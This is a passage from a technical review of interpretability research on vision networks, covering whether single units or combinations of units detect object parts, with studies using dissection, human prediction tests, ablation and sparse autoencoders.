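Larger parts tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.7 between size and score. This may be partly because the same error in placing a box reduces the overlap more for a small part. If a box for an eye 20 pixels wide is 10 pixels too far to the left, the overlap is 33% and the detection fails. The same error with a head 100 pixels wide leaves an overlap of 82%. But size doesn't fully explain the scores, since human heads and the wheels of bicycles and motorbikes scored around 60 while covering only about a fifth of the object. When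 the researchers blacked out parts of photographs, they found that the parts the network relied on most for recognition also tended to have better detectors.

### Why the pictures look more impressive than the counts

For the second count, two annotators looked at each of the 256 fifth-layer filters separately for each kind of object. They saw the ten images of that object that activated the filter most, with the active regions highlighted, and judged whether at least seven regions showed the same thing. When both judged the same kind of object, they agreed 79% of the time.

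For each kind of object, an average of 7% of the filters, or about 18, matched a part. Another 10% matched something else that the annotators could name, such as a colour, a piece of a part or several parts together, and 3% matched background such as grass. Nearly 80% matched nothing the annotators could identify. Some filters matched different parts on different objects. For example, one responded to wheels on cars, legs on cows and paws on cats.

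By this more lenient standard, 59 of the 105 labelled parts had a filter, compared with 34 in the first count. The annotators also named 29 parts that PASCAL-Part didn't label, including car grilles and the noses of aeroplanes. However, the annotators saw only the strongest responses, whereas the first count included every false alarm. A similar selection hid most of what the unit did in the earlier example of a unit that responds to dogs and flowers.

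The filters that matter most are also unusually easy to name. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues switched off each filter in turn and measured how much the network's score for the correct object fell. On average, only nine filters per kind of object had a clear effect. Switching off those nine together lowered an average score of 69.2 by 48.6 points, while switching off the other 247 lowered it by 28.8. The annotators had matched 40% of the influential filters to a part, and only 18% had no match they could name.

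Someone who picks the most influential filters and looks at the images that activate them most strongly will therefore see a part about 40% of the time, compared with about 7% for filters picked at random. This largely explains why the pictures are impressive even though part filters are rare. It also means that about 14 of the 18 part filters for each kind of object aren't among the nine filters that account for most of the recognition.

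### Depth, architecture and training task

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues repeated the first count in other networks. The table gives the average score of the best combinations across all 105 parts. VGG-16 has five blocks of convolutional layers, and its scores are for the last layer of each block.

| Network and training | Layer or block 3 | Layer or block 4 | Layer or block 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
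| AlexNet, ImageNet then locating objects | 19.1 | 21.1 | 24.2 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet only | 20.0 | 21.5 | 23.2 |
| AlexNet, locating objects only | 14.5 | 16.2 | 18.2 |
| AlexNet, scenes such as kitchens and beaches | 17.5 | 17.6 | 18.1 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet then locating objects | 12.9 | 21.5 | 26.1 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet only | 12.4 | 19.6 | 22.1 |

Scores rose towards the output in every network, though barely in the one trained on scenes. A deeper network didn't necessarily have better part detectors. VGG-16 scored higher than AlexNet after learning to locate objects, but slightly lower with ImageNet training alone. The training task had a clearer effect than depth. The researchers conclude that networks learn parts to the degree their task requires, and a network can often recognise a beach from sand and water without detecting any part of an object.

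### Network Dissection

Scene networks did much better in a count that included more than parts. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared units with 1,197 labelled concepts, including parts, colours, textures, materials, objects and whole scenes. They enlarged each unit's feature map to the size of the photograph and marked where its activation was in the top 0.5% of all its activations. For each concept, they divided the area that was both marked and labelled by the area that was marked, labelled or both. A unit counted as a detector for the concept if this overlap score exceeded 0.04, and a unit that passed for several concepts received only the best-matching label.

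A score of 0.04 is a low threshold. Suppose a test set has a million pixels, a unit is active on 5,000 of them, and eyes cover 1,000. If the unit covers 250 of the eye pixels, its score is 250/5,750, or 0.043, so it counts as an eye detector even though 95% of its active area is something else. But if eyes covered only 150 pixels, a unit active on 5,000 pixels would score 0.03 and fail even if it covered every eye pixel. The rule can therefore accept poor detectors of larger parts and reject good detectors of very small ones. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changes the counts but not the ranking of networks.

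The longer account by Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, includes a count by people for comparison. Raters wrote short descriptions of the units of an AlexNet trained on scenes, and other raters checked them. These are the numbers of units whose descriptions passed:

| Description | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
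| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| No accepted description | 39 | 130 | 137 | 126 | 62 |

The layers progress clearly from colours and textures to objects, with no layer of parts in between. Parts and objects both become more common in the third layer, and objects outnumber parts by about seven to one in the last three layers. Only 16 of the 256 fifth-layer units, or 6%, matched a part.

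A deeper scene network shows slight evidence that parts come before whole objects. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied a similar method to VGG-16, using another network to label the images. The last convolutional layer had detectors for 51 objects and 22 parts, while two layers earlier there were detectors for 28 objects and 25 parts. They also examined a network that generates pictures of kitchens, in which the layer with the most detectors had 41 units for parts and only 19 for whole objects.

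Networks trained on scenes had more detectors overall than networks trained on ImageNet, mainly because they had more object detectors. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found more part detectors in networks trained on ImageNet than in networks trained on scenes. Both results would make sense if networks tend to learn the pieces of whatever they classify, since scenes are made of objects and objects are made of parts. Networks trained without human labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, had many texture detectors but few object detectors.

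Tripling the number of units in AlexNet's fifth layer increased the number of different concepts it detected, as we would expect if units had been sharing features because there were too few of them. Increasing the number further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added little. Batch normalization greatly reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet while slightly improving its accuracy. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalization makes it easier for training to mix the units of a layer. That can't be the full explanation, since ResNets also use batch normalization and had the most detectors of all the architectures tested.

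Calling these units "detectors" may also overstate their reliability. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) measured how many images of an object a unit missed and how often it responded to other objects. Even the most selective units in AlexNet did badly on one or both measures, as did units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1) that Network Dissection had labelled as object detectors. The paper tested for whole objects, so a good wheel detector would fail because many kinds of vehicle have wheels.

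One unit in the 2020 work on VGG-16 clearly carries information about aeroplanes, which seems to contradict this, but most of the images that activate it show something else. The unit distinguished ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from the other 998 with 85.6% accuracy, a figure that gives aeroplanes and everything else equal weight. If it is right 85.6% of the time for each, then among 1,000 images with one from each class, it responds to about 1.7 of the two aeroplanes and about 144 other images.

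### Are single units special?

In the first layer-mixing example, rotating an eye unit and a mouth unit produced two units that were harder to name. If real layers have no preferred directions, arbitrary mixtures of units should be about as easy to name as the units themselves. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) concluded that this was the case in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took random weighted sums of a layer's units and found the images that gave the highest totals. In AlexNet and a network that reads handwritten digits, these images seemed to have as much in common as the images that most strongly activated single units. The researchers argued that meaning lies in the whole space of activations rather than in individual units.

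Bau and colleagues tested the same idea by counting detected concepts. They applied a random rotation to the 256 fifth-layer units of an AlexNet trained on scenes, making each new unit a mixture of the old ones, and ran Network Dissection again. The number of different concepts detected fell by 80%, and by less with smaller rotations. The rotation loses no information. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the upper layers, accuracy was 51.7% on the rotated layer and 51.9% on the original. They also repeated the rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet, and the number of concepts fell in both.

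The two results differ mainly because the researchers examined different sets of images. Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the images that produced the strongest responses, and judged them by eye. Zhou and colleagues describe mixtures of units for which those images consistently showed heads, just as they did for a head unit. Across the whole collection, however, the mixtures overlapped with heads less than the head unit did.

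The rotation test is the better evidence because it uses the whole collection and a fixed rule. Its result also agrees with the mathematics of ReLU, which removes most of the freedom to mix units. But the test compares single units only with random mixtures, and a chosen mixture might match eyes or mouths much better than any single unit. This seems worth checking, given the number of filters in the best combinations for cows' heads and muzzles.

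### Networks trained on faces

Even when a network processes only faces, whether it has units for eyes and mouths appears to depend on what it has to learn about the faces.

*Do Deep Neural Networks Learn Facial Action Units When Doing Expression Recognition?* (2015) reports that several third-layer filters in networks trained to classify facial expressions responded most strongly to regions matching the facial movements that psychologists use to describe expressions. These include a stretched mouth, a lowered brow and a wrinkled nose. Such filters would be useful because expressions consist largely of these movements. But the evidence comes from the ten training images that activated each filter most strongly, so it has the same weakness as other evidence of this kind.

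Networks that identify people look different. In *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020) studied the 512 units just below the output of such a network, using 22,357 images of 3,531 people. They measured how well random subsets of these units could be used to determine whether two images showed the same person, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All 512 units together scored almost 1, 16 units scored 0.95, and two scored 0.72. Which units they kept made little difference.

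Every unit helped to separate people. If only a few had specialised in identity, most small random sets would have missed them. The units' responses were also almost uncorrelated. Differences between people accounted for 69% of the variation in an average unit's response, though this figure is somewhat inflated because, with so few images per person, grouping the images at random would account for about 16%. A person's gender accounted for less than 1% of a unit's variation and the viewing angle for even less, yet all the units together predicted gender correctly 91% of the time. Parde and colleagues conclude that meaning in this layer lies in directions across many units, but they didn't test for eyes or mouths.

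In *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) examined all the layers of a VGG-16 trained to recognise faces. Every layer had units whose responses differed among 50 celebrities. In later layers, a growing share of these units responded to several people rather than one. Maps of where these units were active highlighted the eyes, nose and mouth. But the maps show whole groups of units, so they can't distinguish a layer with separate eye and mouth units from one in which every unit uses both features.

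An extra training target can produce the separate units. *Activation Template Matching Loss for Explainable Face Recognition* (2022) describes a face network trained partly to make each unit respond to one region. It reports one unit for the mouth, one for the nose and one for each eye, each responding to the same part across different people. In the same network without the extra target, the strongest responses fell on regions with no obvious meaning. This closely resembles the result of Zhang, Wu and Zhu's part penalty for animals.

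A network that only has to distinguish faces from other things may not need to detect parts. *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks* (2024) describes five networks that first learned to recognise objects and then to separate faces from objects. Between 10% and 20% of the units in the last layer came to respond more strongly to faces, and the networks were sensitive to whether a face was upright. These units respond to the arrangement of a whole face, which is different from detecting an eye.

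### Parts or patches of texture

A unit can respond to eyes without representing eyes the way people do. The InceptionV1 unit that seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads turned out to respond to fur. If a network can classify photographs from small patches of texture and colour, many apparent part detectors could be responding to those patches.

Small patches contain a surprising amount of information. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a variant of ResNet-50 that examines patches of 33 by 33 pixels separately and ignores how they are arranged. Its top five predictions included the correct class for 87.6% of photographs. With patches of only 17 by 17 pixels, it did as well as AlexNet. A network can therefore recognise many objects without using the positions of parts such as eyes and noses relative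 to each other. But this network was built to ignore arrangement, and an ordinary one might work differently.

Geirhos and others had earlier tested ordinary networks with images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The networks mostly chose the texture, whereas people mostly chose the shape, so many researchers came to describe convolutional networks as biased towards texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) criticise this test because the texture filled the background as well as the object and often included pieces of the other object's shape, and because people answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines.

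Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. They smoothed away texture, or cut each photograph into a grid and shuffled the squares. A three-by-three grid destroys the overall shape but leaves squares about 75 pixels wide, large enough to keep many parts whole. A six-by-six grid leaves squares about 37 pixels wide and also breaks up many parts. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained.

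| | Texture smoothed | Three-by-three shuffle | Six-by-six shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | – | – | 62% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | – | – | 65% |
| People | – | – | 76% |

The ordinary ResNet-50 needed shapes of roughly the size of a part, but not most of the fine texture or the overall arrangement. This is evidence against the idea that part-like units respond only to texture. It doesn't show that the shapes are parts with names, since half a wheel with some road beneath it is also a local shape. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found filters that responded to pieces of parts or to a part together with its surroundings.

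The comparison with people also needs care because Burgert and colleagues mostly chose photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, and shuffling adds sharp edges that the training photographs didn't have. Modern training more than doubled the same architecture's remaining accuracy, so dependence on local shape isn't a fixed property of convolutional networks.

### Counts in newer networks

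Recent counts cover many more concepts but are less informative about parts. *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) labelled the units in all 12 layers of four vision transformers. It used CLIP-Dissect, which compares the images that activate a unit most strongly with a list of 20,000 common English words and chooses the word that fits best according to CLIP. Colours dominated the first layer and had almost disappeared by the last, while animals, plants and objects became more common. The early layers each detected fewer than 100 different concepts, and the late layers about twice as many.

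Vision transformers progress from simple features to complex ones, which is relevant to the familiar account of edges, parts and objects. Small receptive fields can't explain this progression, because a vision transformer can compare distant regions of the image from its first layer. The progression must come from training or from the task.

But Dorszewski and colleagues had no category for parts. CLIP-Dissect also labels whole images, so a unit that responds to cats' eyes could easily get the label "cat". The researchers kept only labels that fitted better than the average for their layer, which left roughly 320 of the 768 units in each layer whatever the units were like. That number therefore doesn't measure the share of units people could name.

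In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) deal with one of these problems by cropping each image to the region that activated the unit before labelling the unit. This makes an eye unit more likely to be recognised as one. However, they then average the CLIP representations of the cropped images, so a unit that responds to both eyes and wheels may get a label that fits neither.

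Automatic labels can also change when researchers repeat the procedure. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compares repeated runs of Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect on a ResNet50, a vision transformer and ConvNeXt-Base, a newer convolutional network. Network Dissection's labels were most consistent for the vision transformer and least consistent for ConvNeXt-Base. An "eye" label from a single run on a network like ConvNeXt is therefore weak evidence of an eye detector until other runs, or another kind of test, confirm it.

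## Tests with human judges and with units switched off

If a unit detects eyes, people who have seen images that activate it strongly should be able to predict how it will respond to new photographs. Switching it off should also make the network worse at tasks that depend on eyes. A unit that Network Dissection labels as an eye detector may fail either test. Researchers have run both kinds of test on many units, but rarely on units chosen because they seemed to detect parts.

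### Predicting which photograph excites a unit

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well people could predict the responses of units in InceptionV1. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly excited a unit and nine that excited it least, then chose which of two new photographs excited it more.

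Ten participants chose correctly 92% of the time when the examples were photographs and 82% when they were optimised images. Without examples, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment, 23 people scored 91% with photographs and 72% with optimised images. When people saw only one strongly exciting image, the scores fell to 73% and 64%. Optimised images were less useful than photographs here, although one argument for them is that they isolate what a unit responds to.

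People with experience of convolutional networks did no better than people without it. Units that earlier researchers had picked as especially interpretable weren't significantly easier for the judges than random ones, so careful selection of units may matter less than critics had feared.

However, Borowski and colleagues deliberately made the task easy. One of the two new photographs came from those that activate the unit most and the other from those that activate it least. For the invented unit with an activation of 10 for dog faces and 6 for flowers, all nine examples would show dogs, and so would the correct answer. A participant who thought the unit detected only dogs would get every trial right.

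### Nine networks and a harder task

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the same task to compare nine networks. They thought larger networks might be easier to understand, partly because having more units would reduce the need for superposition. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from over 1,900 people, and about 76,000 passed their quality checks.

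With photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time, and the differences between networks were small. None of the networks was easier to understand than InceptionV1, which was almost a decade old. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, were slightly harder to understand. Training on 400 million images instead of about one million didn't help either.

The researchers then made the task harder for two of the networks by using new photographs with less extreme activations. Accuracy fell sharply even when the photographs came from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. In this harder task, people's accuracy was close to chance when the examples were optimised images. The units that were easiest in the original task didn't reliably stay easy.

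This could happen with the dog-and-flower unit, because a photograph from the 95th percentile of its activations would show a flower, and nine pictures of dogs wouldn't help anyone choose it. Zimmermann and colleagues found that real units' activations tapered off smoothly instead of forming separate groups, so they argue that the harder photographs test the same behaviour. But the photographs' content could also change gradually as activations fall. Either way, people had mostly learned to recognise a unit's strongest responses.

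### Replacing the participants with a program

Testing every unit of InceptionV1 this way would cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) therefore replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model trained to match human judgements of how similar two images are.

For each new photograph, their program calculates the average similarity to the strongly exciting examples and subtracts the average similarity to the weakly exciting ones. If one photograph gets 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 and the other gets 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, the program favours the first. It converts the gap between the two results into a probability of choosing correctly. A unit's score is the average of that probability over 20 trials.

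The scores correlated with human results at 0.80 for single units, close to the limit of 0.82 set by noise in the human data. For whole-network averages, the correlation was 0.98. The researchers also used the program to pick the untested units in two networks that it predicted would be easiest and hardest, and 236 new participants found them easy and hard as predicted.

They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The network averages ranged only from 0.80 to 0.91, with InceptionV1 highest. Networks that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately tended to score lower (correlation about −0.5). Wider layers tended to score higher, as we would expect if superposition makes units harder to understand, but other differences between layers could also explain this.

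In a ResNet-50, the average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training photographs, then fell while accuracy kept improving. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel suggest that units first learn simple features such as colours and later replace them with more complex ones. The score was above chance even before training, apparently because many untrained units depended on colour. A high score therefore doesn't show that a unit detects a part, or even that it has learned anything.

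### Choosing by elimination

In the two-photograph task, people can also succeed by working out what a unit doesn't respond to. If the nine weakly exciting images all show corn and one of the new photographs does too, the other is probably the right answer. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the strongly exciting examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal little about what it detects. People were still right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer.

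This can change which network looks easier to understand. The ResNet-50 originally scored higher than the transformer, 83% to 80%, but it is 23 points above its new baseline and the transformer is about 26 points above its own. The automated score also uses the weakly exciting images, so it may have the same problem. Small differences in either ranking, including InceptionV1's narrow lead, are therefore weak evidence that one network is more interpretable than another.

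*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a version of the test that makes elimination harder. Both new images are the same photograph with a different part covered in each, and people choose the one that excites the unit more. A vision transformer was significantly harder to predict than ResNet50 or VGG16. But the units came from the output layer, so the result doesn't show whether people could predict hidden units.

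Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with two other tasks. After seeing examples, participants either clicked where they expected a feature to respond in a new photograph or described the feature in words. The features came from sparse autoencoders instead of single units, and all the networks were vision transformers. The analysis covers 13,400 responses from 377 people. In the table, random clicking would score about 50, and agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions were.

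| Network | What it learned from | Clicking score | Agreement | Confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, a smaller model | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

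ViT-B did better than the four general-purpose models of the same size. People were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest scores for both clicking and agreement, so people's confidence is a poor guide to how well they understand a model.

Networks whose features responded to small, compact regions had higher scores on both tasks. This gives some support for part detectors, which should respond to compact regions, but a patch of fur can be as compact as an eye. Colin and colleagues found no significant relation between interpretability and ImageNet accuracy, but they tested only six networks, which is too few to show that no relation exists. Their estimated correlations ranged from −0.48 to −0.60, about the same as in the 835 networks.

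### Switching off class-selective units

People may be able to predict the activation of a unit that the network hardly uses. To test how much a network depends on a unit, researchers ablate it, which means they fix its activation, usually at zero, and measure how much worse the network performs. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues used ablation in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) to test whether the most selective units matter most to the network.

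Each unit's class selectivity was measured as (a − b)/(a + b), where a is its average activation for the class that activates it most and b is its average for all the other classes. A unit that responds to only one class scores 1, and one that responds equally to every class scores 0.

In a network that classifies handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. The negative correlation came mostly from the early layers and was absent in later ones. Selective units weren't more important in a 50-layer ImageNet network either. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units, or optimising images for them, may be misleading.

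But class selectivity isn't the same as selectivity for a part, as the researchers acknowledged. A detector for a part that many classes share would look unselective. Six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are animals, for example. An ideal eye detector with an average activation of 1 for each animal class and 0 for each vehicle class would have a = 1 and b = 5/9, so its selectivity would be only 0.29.

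### Damage to particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the test but measured accuracy separately for each class. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, they switched off a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

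The two results are compatible because a 23-point loss on one of 365 equally common classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Accuracy on some other classes also rises slightly when a unit is switched off, which further reduces the overall loss. For more than half of the fifth-layer units, switching off the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Switching off selective units tended to cause the largest losses on a single class, although selectivity was a poor guide to the effect on overall accuracy.

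Choosing the worst-affected class out of 365 makes every unit look more important than it is, because some classes will lose accuracy by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared single units with random mixtures of units. Removing a mixture did less damage to its worst-affected class than removing a single unit did, so the number of classes doesn't fully explain the single units' effect. This result agrees with the rotation test in Network Dissection, where single units matched more concepts than random mixtures did.

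One of the researchers' examples was a unit that responded to wheels, a semantic part, in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. Removing the unit harmed performance most on classes in which wheels are an important part. This is better evidence of a part detector than a set of pictures, because it shows that the network uses the unit for objects with that part. The researchers didn't report a similar test for eyes or mouths.

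Bau and colleagues removed groups of units from the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16 scene network. The four most important units for recognising ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. In the table, accuracy on ski resorts is how often the network correctly tells them apart from all other scenes, and guessing would score 50%.

| Units removed, out of 512 | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy on all 365 classes |
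|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The four most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | Not given |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Averaged over all 365 scene classes, removing the 20 units most important to a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 instead lowered it by only 3.6 points. Bau and colleagues chose the important units on training photographs and measured accuracy on new ones, so the result doesn't come from picking units that happened to matter for the test photographs. Units that were important to many classes also tended to match labelled concepts more closely. This fits the idea that classifiers learn reusable pieces, although most of the pieces this network learned were whole objects.

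### Removing trees and adding doors

Researchers can see directly what a unit contributes to the picture in a network that generates images. Bau and colleagues tested a network that generates images of churches and their surroundings. They removed the 20 units in one layer that best matched trees, which reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3% across 10,000 images. The buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where trees had covered them.

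They then forced 20 door units to be active at chosen positions. This produced a door of a suitable size and style on a building, but almost never in the sky or on a tree. So "door unit" is a reasonable name, but the units don't produce a door by themselves. Later layers determine the effect of their activity, depending on what else is in the picture.

Some objects are harder to remove. *GAN Dissection* (2018) describes a similar network for conference rooms, in which removing 20 of 512 units erased most of the people, curtains and windows but only made the tables and chairs smaller. The paper suggests that the network had learned to treat chairs as essential to a conference room. Another explanation may be that more than 20 units contribute to chairs. Removing only some of those units can't show which explanation is right.

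### Training networks to be more or less selective

Ablation tests whether a trained network relies on its selective units, but another network might learn the task without any. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested this by training networks to reduce E(task) − α × selectivity, where E(task) is the error on the task and selectivity is the average class selectivity of the units. A negative α discourages selective units and a positive α encourages them.

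Penalizing selectivity in a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. When average selectivity fell to 0.12, accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of 2.5 didn't affect accuracy, and reducing it almost to zero lowered accuracy by about 2 points. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested.

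The selectivity might have moved from single units into combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching for the weighted combinations with the highest selectivity. These combinations also became less selective as the penalty grew, so the selectivity hadn't simply moved into them.

This is consistent with the damage that Zhou and colleagues found. In the two-weight network, setting w₁ to zero destroys the output, but training could have produced many other values of w₁ that work equally well. Similarly, a scene network can depend on its bed unit even if different training would have produced an equally accurate network without one.

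The CIFAR-10 network with an average selectivity close to zero can't have many eye detectors, since an ideal one has a selectivity of 0.29. It could evidently classify the photographs almost as well without them, though these photographs are so small that eyes may not be very useful.

It is less clear why encouraging selectivity was so harmful. Zhang, Wu and Zhu's part penalty also pushed each filter towards one category, but it raised VGG-16's accuracy at classifying six kinds of animal. Their penalty applied only to the top convolutional layers, but Leavitt and Morcos saw similar effects when they restricted theirs to the final three. The smaller number of classes or the reward for finding one compact part may explain the difference, but neither experiment tested this.

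Leavitt and Morcos later suggested, in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), that class selectivity in single units may be a "red herring" for understanding networks. That seems too strong if the goal is to understand how a particular trained network works, since removing some of its selective units clearly damages specific abilities. Selectivity may also matter during training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that it is important for learning in the first few passes through the data, an effect that tests on finished networks would miss.

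### What ablation can't show

A test that removes one unit at a time can miss an important feature if another unit duplicates it. Suppose two units each output 1 when an eye is present, and the next layer detects an eye if their sum is above 0.5. Removing either unit doesn't change the result, but removing both stops the network from detecting eyes. Leavitt and Morcos point to work by Amjad and colleagues, who found that selectivity seemed unimportant when they removed single units but beneficial when they removed several together.

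Switching a unit off can also make it seem more important than it is. A unit that outputs 5 for every image carries no information, but the next layer's biases may have adjusted during training to offset that 5. Setting the unit to zero would then do a lot of damage, while fixing it at its average would do none. In Morcos and colleagues' networks, however, fixing units at their average was more harmful than setting them to zero. One possible reason is that ReLU units often output zero anyway, so the later layers were trained with many zero inputs. The measured importance of a unit therefore depends partly on what replaces its activation.

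Joint training also affects where the important units are. Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet with dropout, randomly switching off half of its fifth-layer units at each step. In the finished network, removing a single fifth-layer unit reduced accuracy on any one class much less, and far fewer of the layer's units matched labelled concepts. But removing fourth-layer units now reduced accuracy more, which they describe as compensation. Overall accuracy was only about 2 points lower. So if ablation finds no important eye unit in one layer, the network may still rely on eye detectors in another.

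In Zhou and colleagues' tests, batch normalization also reduced how much removing a single unit hurt accuracy on any one class. Morcos and colleagues found that it made units less selective for a single class but made them carry more information about the classes overall. Batch normalization may explain part of the two groups' disagreement, because Morcos and colleagues used it in their convolutional networks, while Zhou and colleagues' main AlexNet didn't have it.

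Even when switching off a unit clearly harms a network's performance, this doesn't establish what the unit detects. Recognition of bedrooms would suffer whether the unit responded to beds, pillows or the texture of bedspreads. To find out which, researchers would also have to change each of these in the photographs and measure how the unit responds.

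## Reading combinations of units and several layers together

Tests on single units can miss what a network represents with several units at once. Researchers therefore look for combinations of units within a layer and, increasingly, across layers. These combinations are often easier to label than single units, but most methods for finding them replace part of the network with an approximation, and some lose much more of the original computation than others.

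### Finding a chosen part with a weighted sum

A linear probe can read a property, such as the presence of an eye, from a layer even if the rest of the network doesn't use that property. Suppose a layer's two units output 3 and 1 for photographs with an eye, and 2 and 2 for photographs without one. A probe that subtracts the second output from the first gets 2 when there is an eye and 0 when there isn't. But if the next layer only adds the two outputs, it gets 4 in both cases, so the presence of an eye doesn't affect the rest of the network.

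Switching off one unit would be misleading here. Without unit 1, the next layer receives 1 for photographs with an eye and 2 for the others, so its result depends on eyes, although it didn't before. A better test removes only the difference that the probe relies on, by replacing both outputs with their average. The next layer still receives 4, which shows that it wasn't using the information.

Bau and colleagues' rotation test left open whether a well-chosen mixture of units would match a part better than any single unit. Fong and Vedaldi examined this in *Net2Vec* (2018) by training a weighted sum of a layer's filters to mark where each labelled concept from Network Dissection appeared. Most concepts needed several filters, and many filters helped represent more than one concept. This agrees with the earlier count of part detectors, in which the best combination for a cow's muzzle used 22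 filters. However, a mixture trained for a concept has much more freedom to fit it than a single filter does, and later layers may not use that mixture.

Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2023) measured how many units must be read together to get information about an image's class, in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations based on Partial Information Decomposition*. Partial information decomposition separates the information that single units provide from information that only a combination provides. Suppose two units each output 0 or 1 at random, and an image shows a cat whenever exactly one of them outputs 1. Neither unit alone gives any information about cats, but the two together show whether the image contains one, so the measure is 2. If either unit alone were enough, the measure would be 1. In small networks that classified handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs,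 the measure fell from layer to layer and during training, so information about the class could be read from fewer units at a time. The measure doesn't cover parts such as eyes.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe finds only the property that the researcher chose. A sparse autoencoder looks for combinations of units without using labels. It learns a large dictionary of patterns and describes each set of activations with as few of them as possible.

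In the earlier three-feature layer, the two units output (1, 0) for an eye, (−0.5, 0.866) for a wheel and (−0.5, −0.866) for a leaf. Suppose an autoencoder has learned these as its three dictionary items, and an unusual wheel produces activations of (−0.45, 0.95).

1. The autoencoder computes a reading for each item from weighted sums of the activations and sets negative readings to zero. The readings are 0 for the eye item, 1.05 for the wheel item and 0 for the leaf item.
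2. It multiplies each item's pattern by its reading and adds the results. This gives 1.05 × (−0.5, 0.866), or about (−0.52, 0.91), which is close to the original.
3. During training, the computer adjusts the weights and patterns to reduce the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction, plus a penalty for using many items.

Researchers, not this process, supply the names "eye", "wheel" and "leaf". They usually name an item by looking at the images that activate it most, so the problems with naming units that way also apply here.

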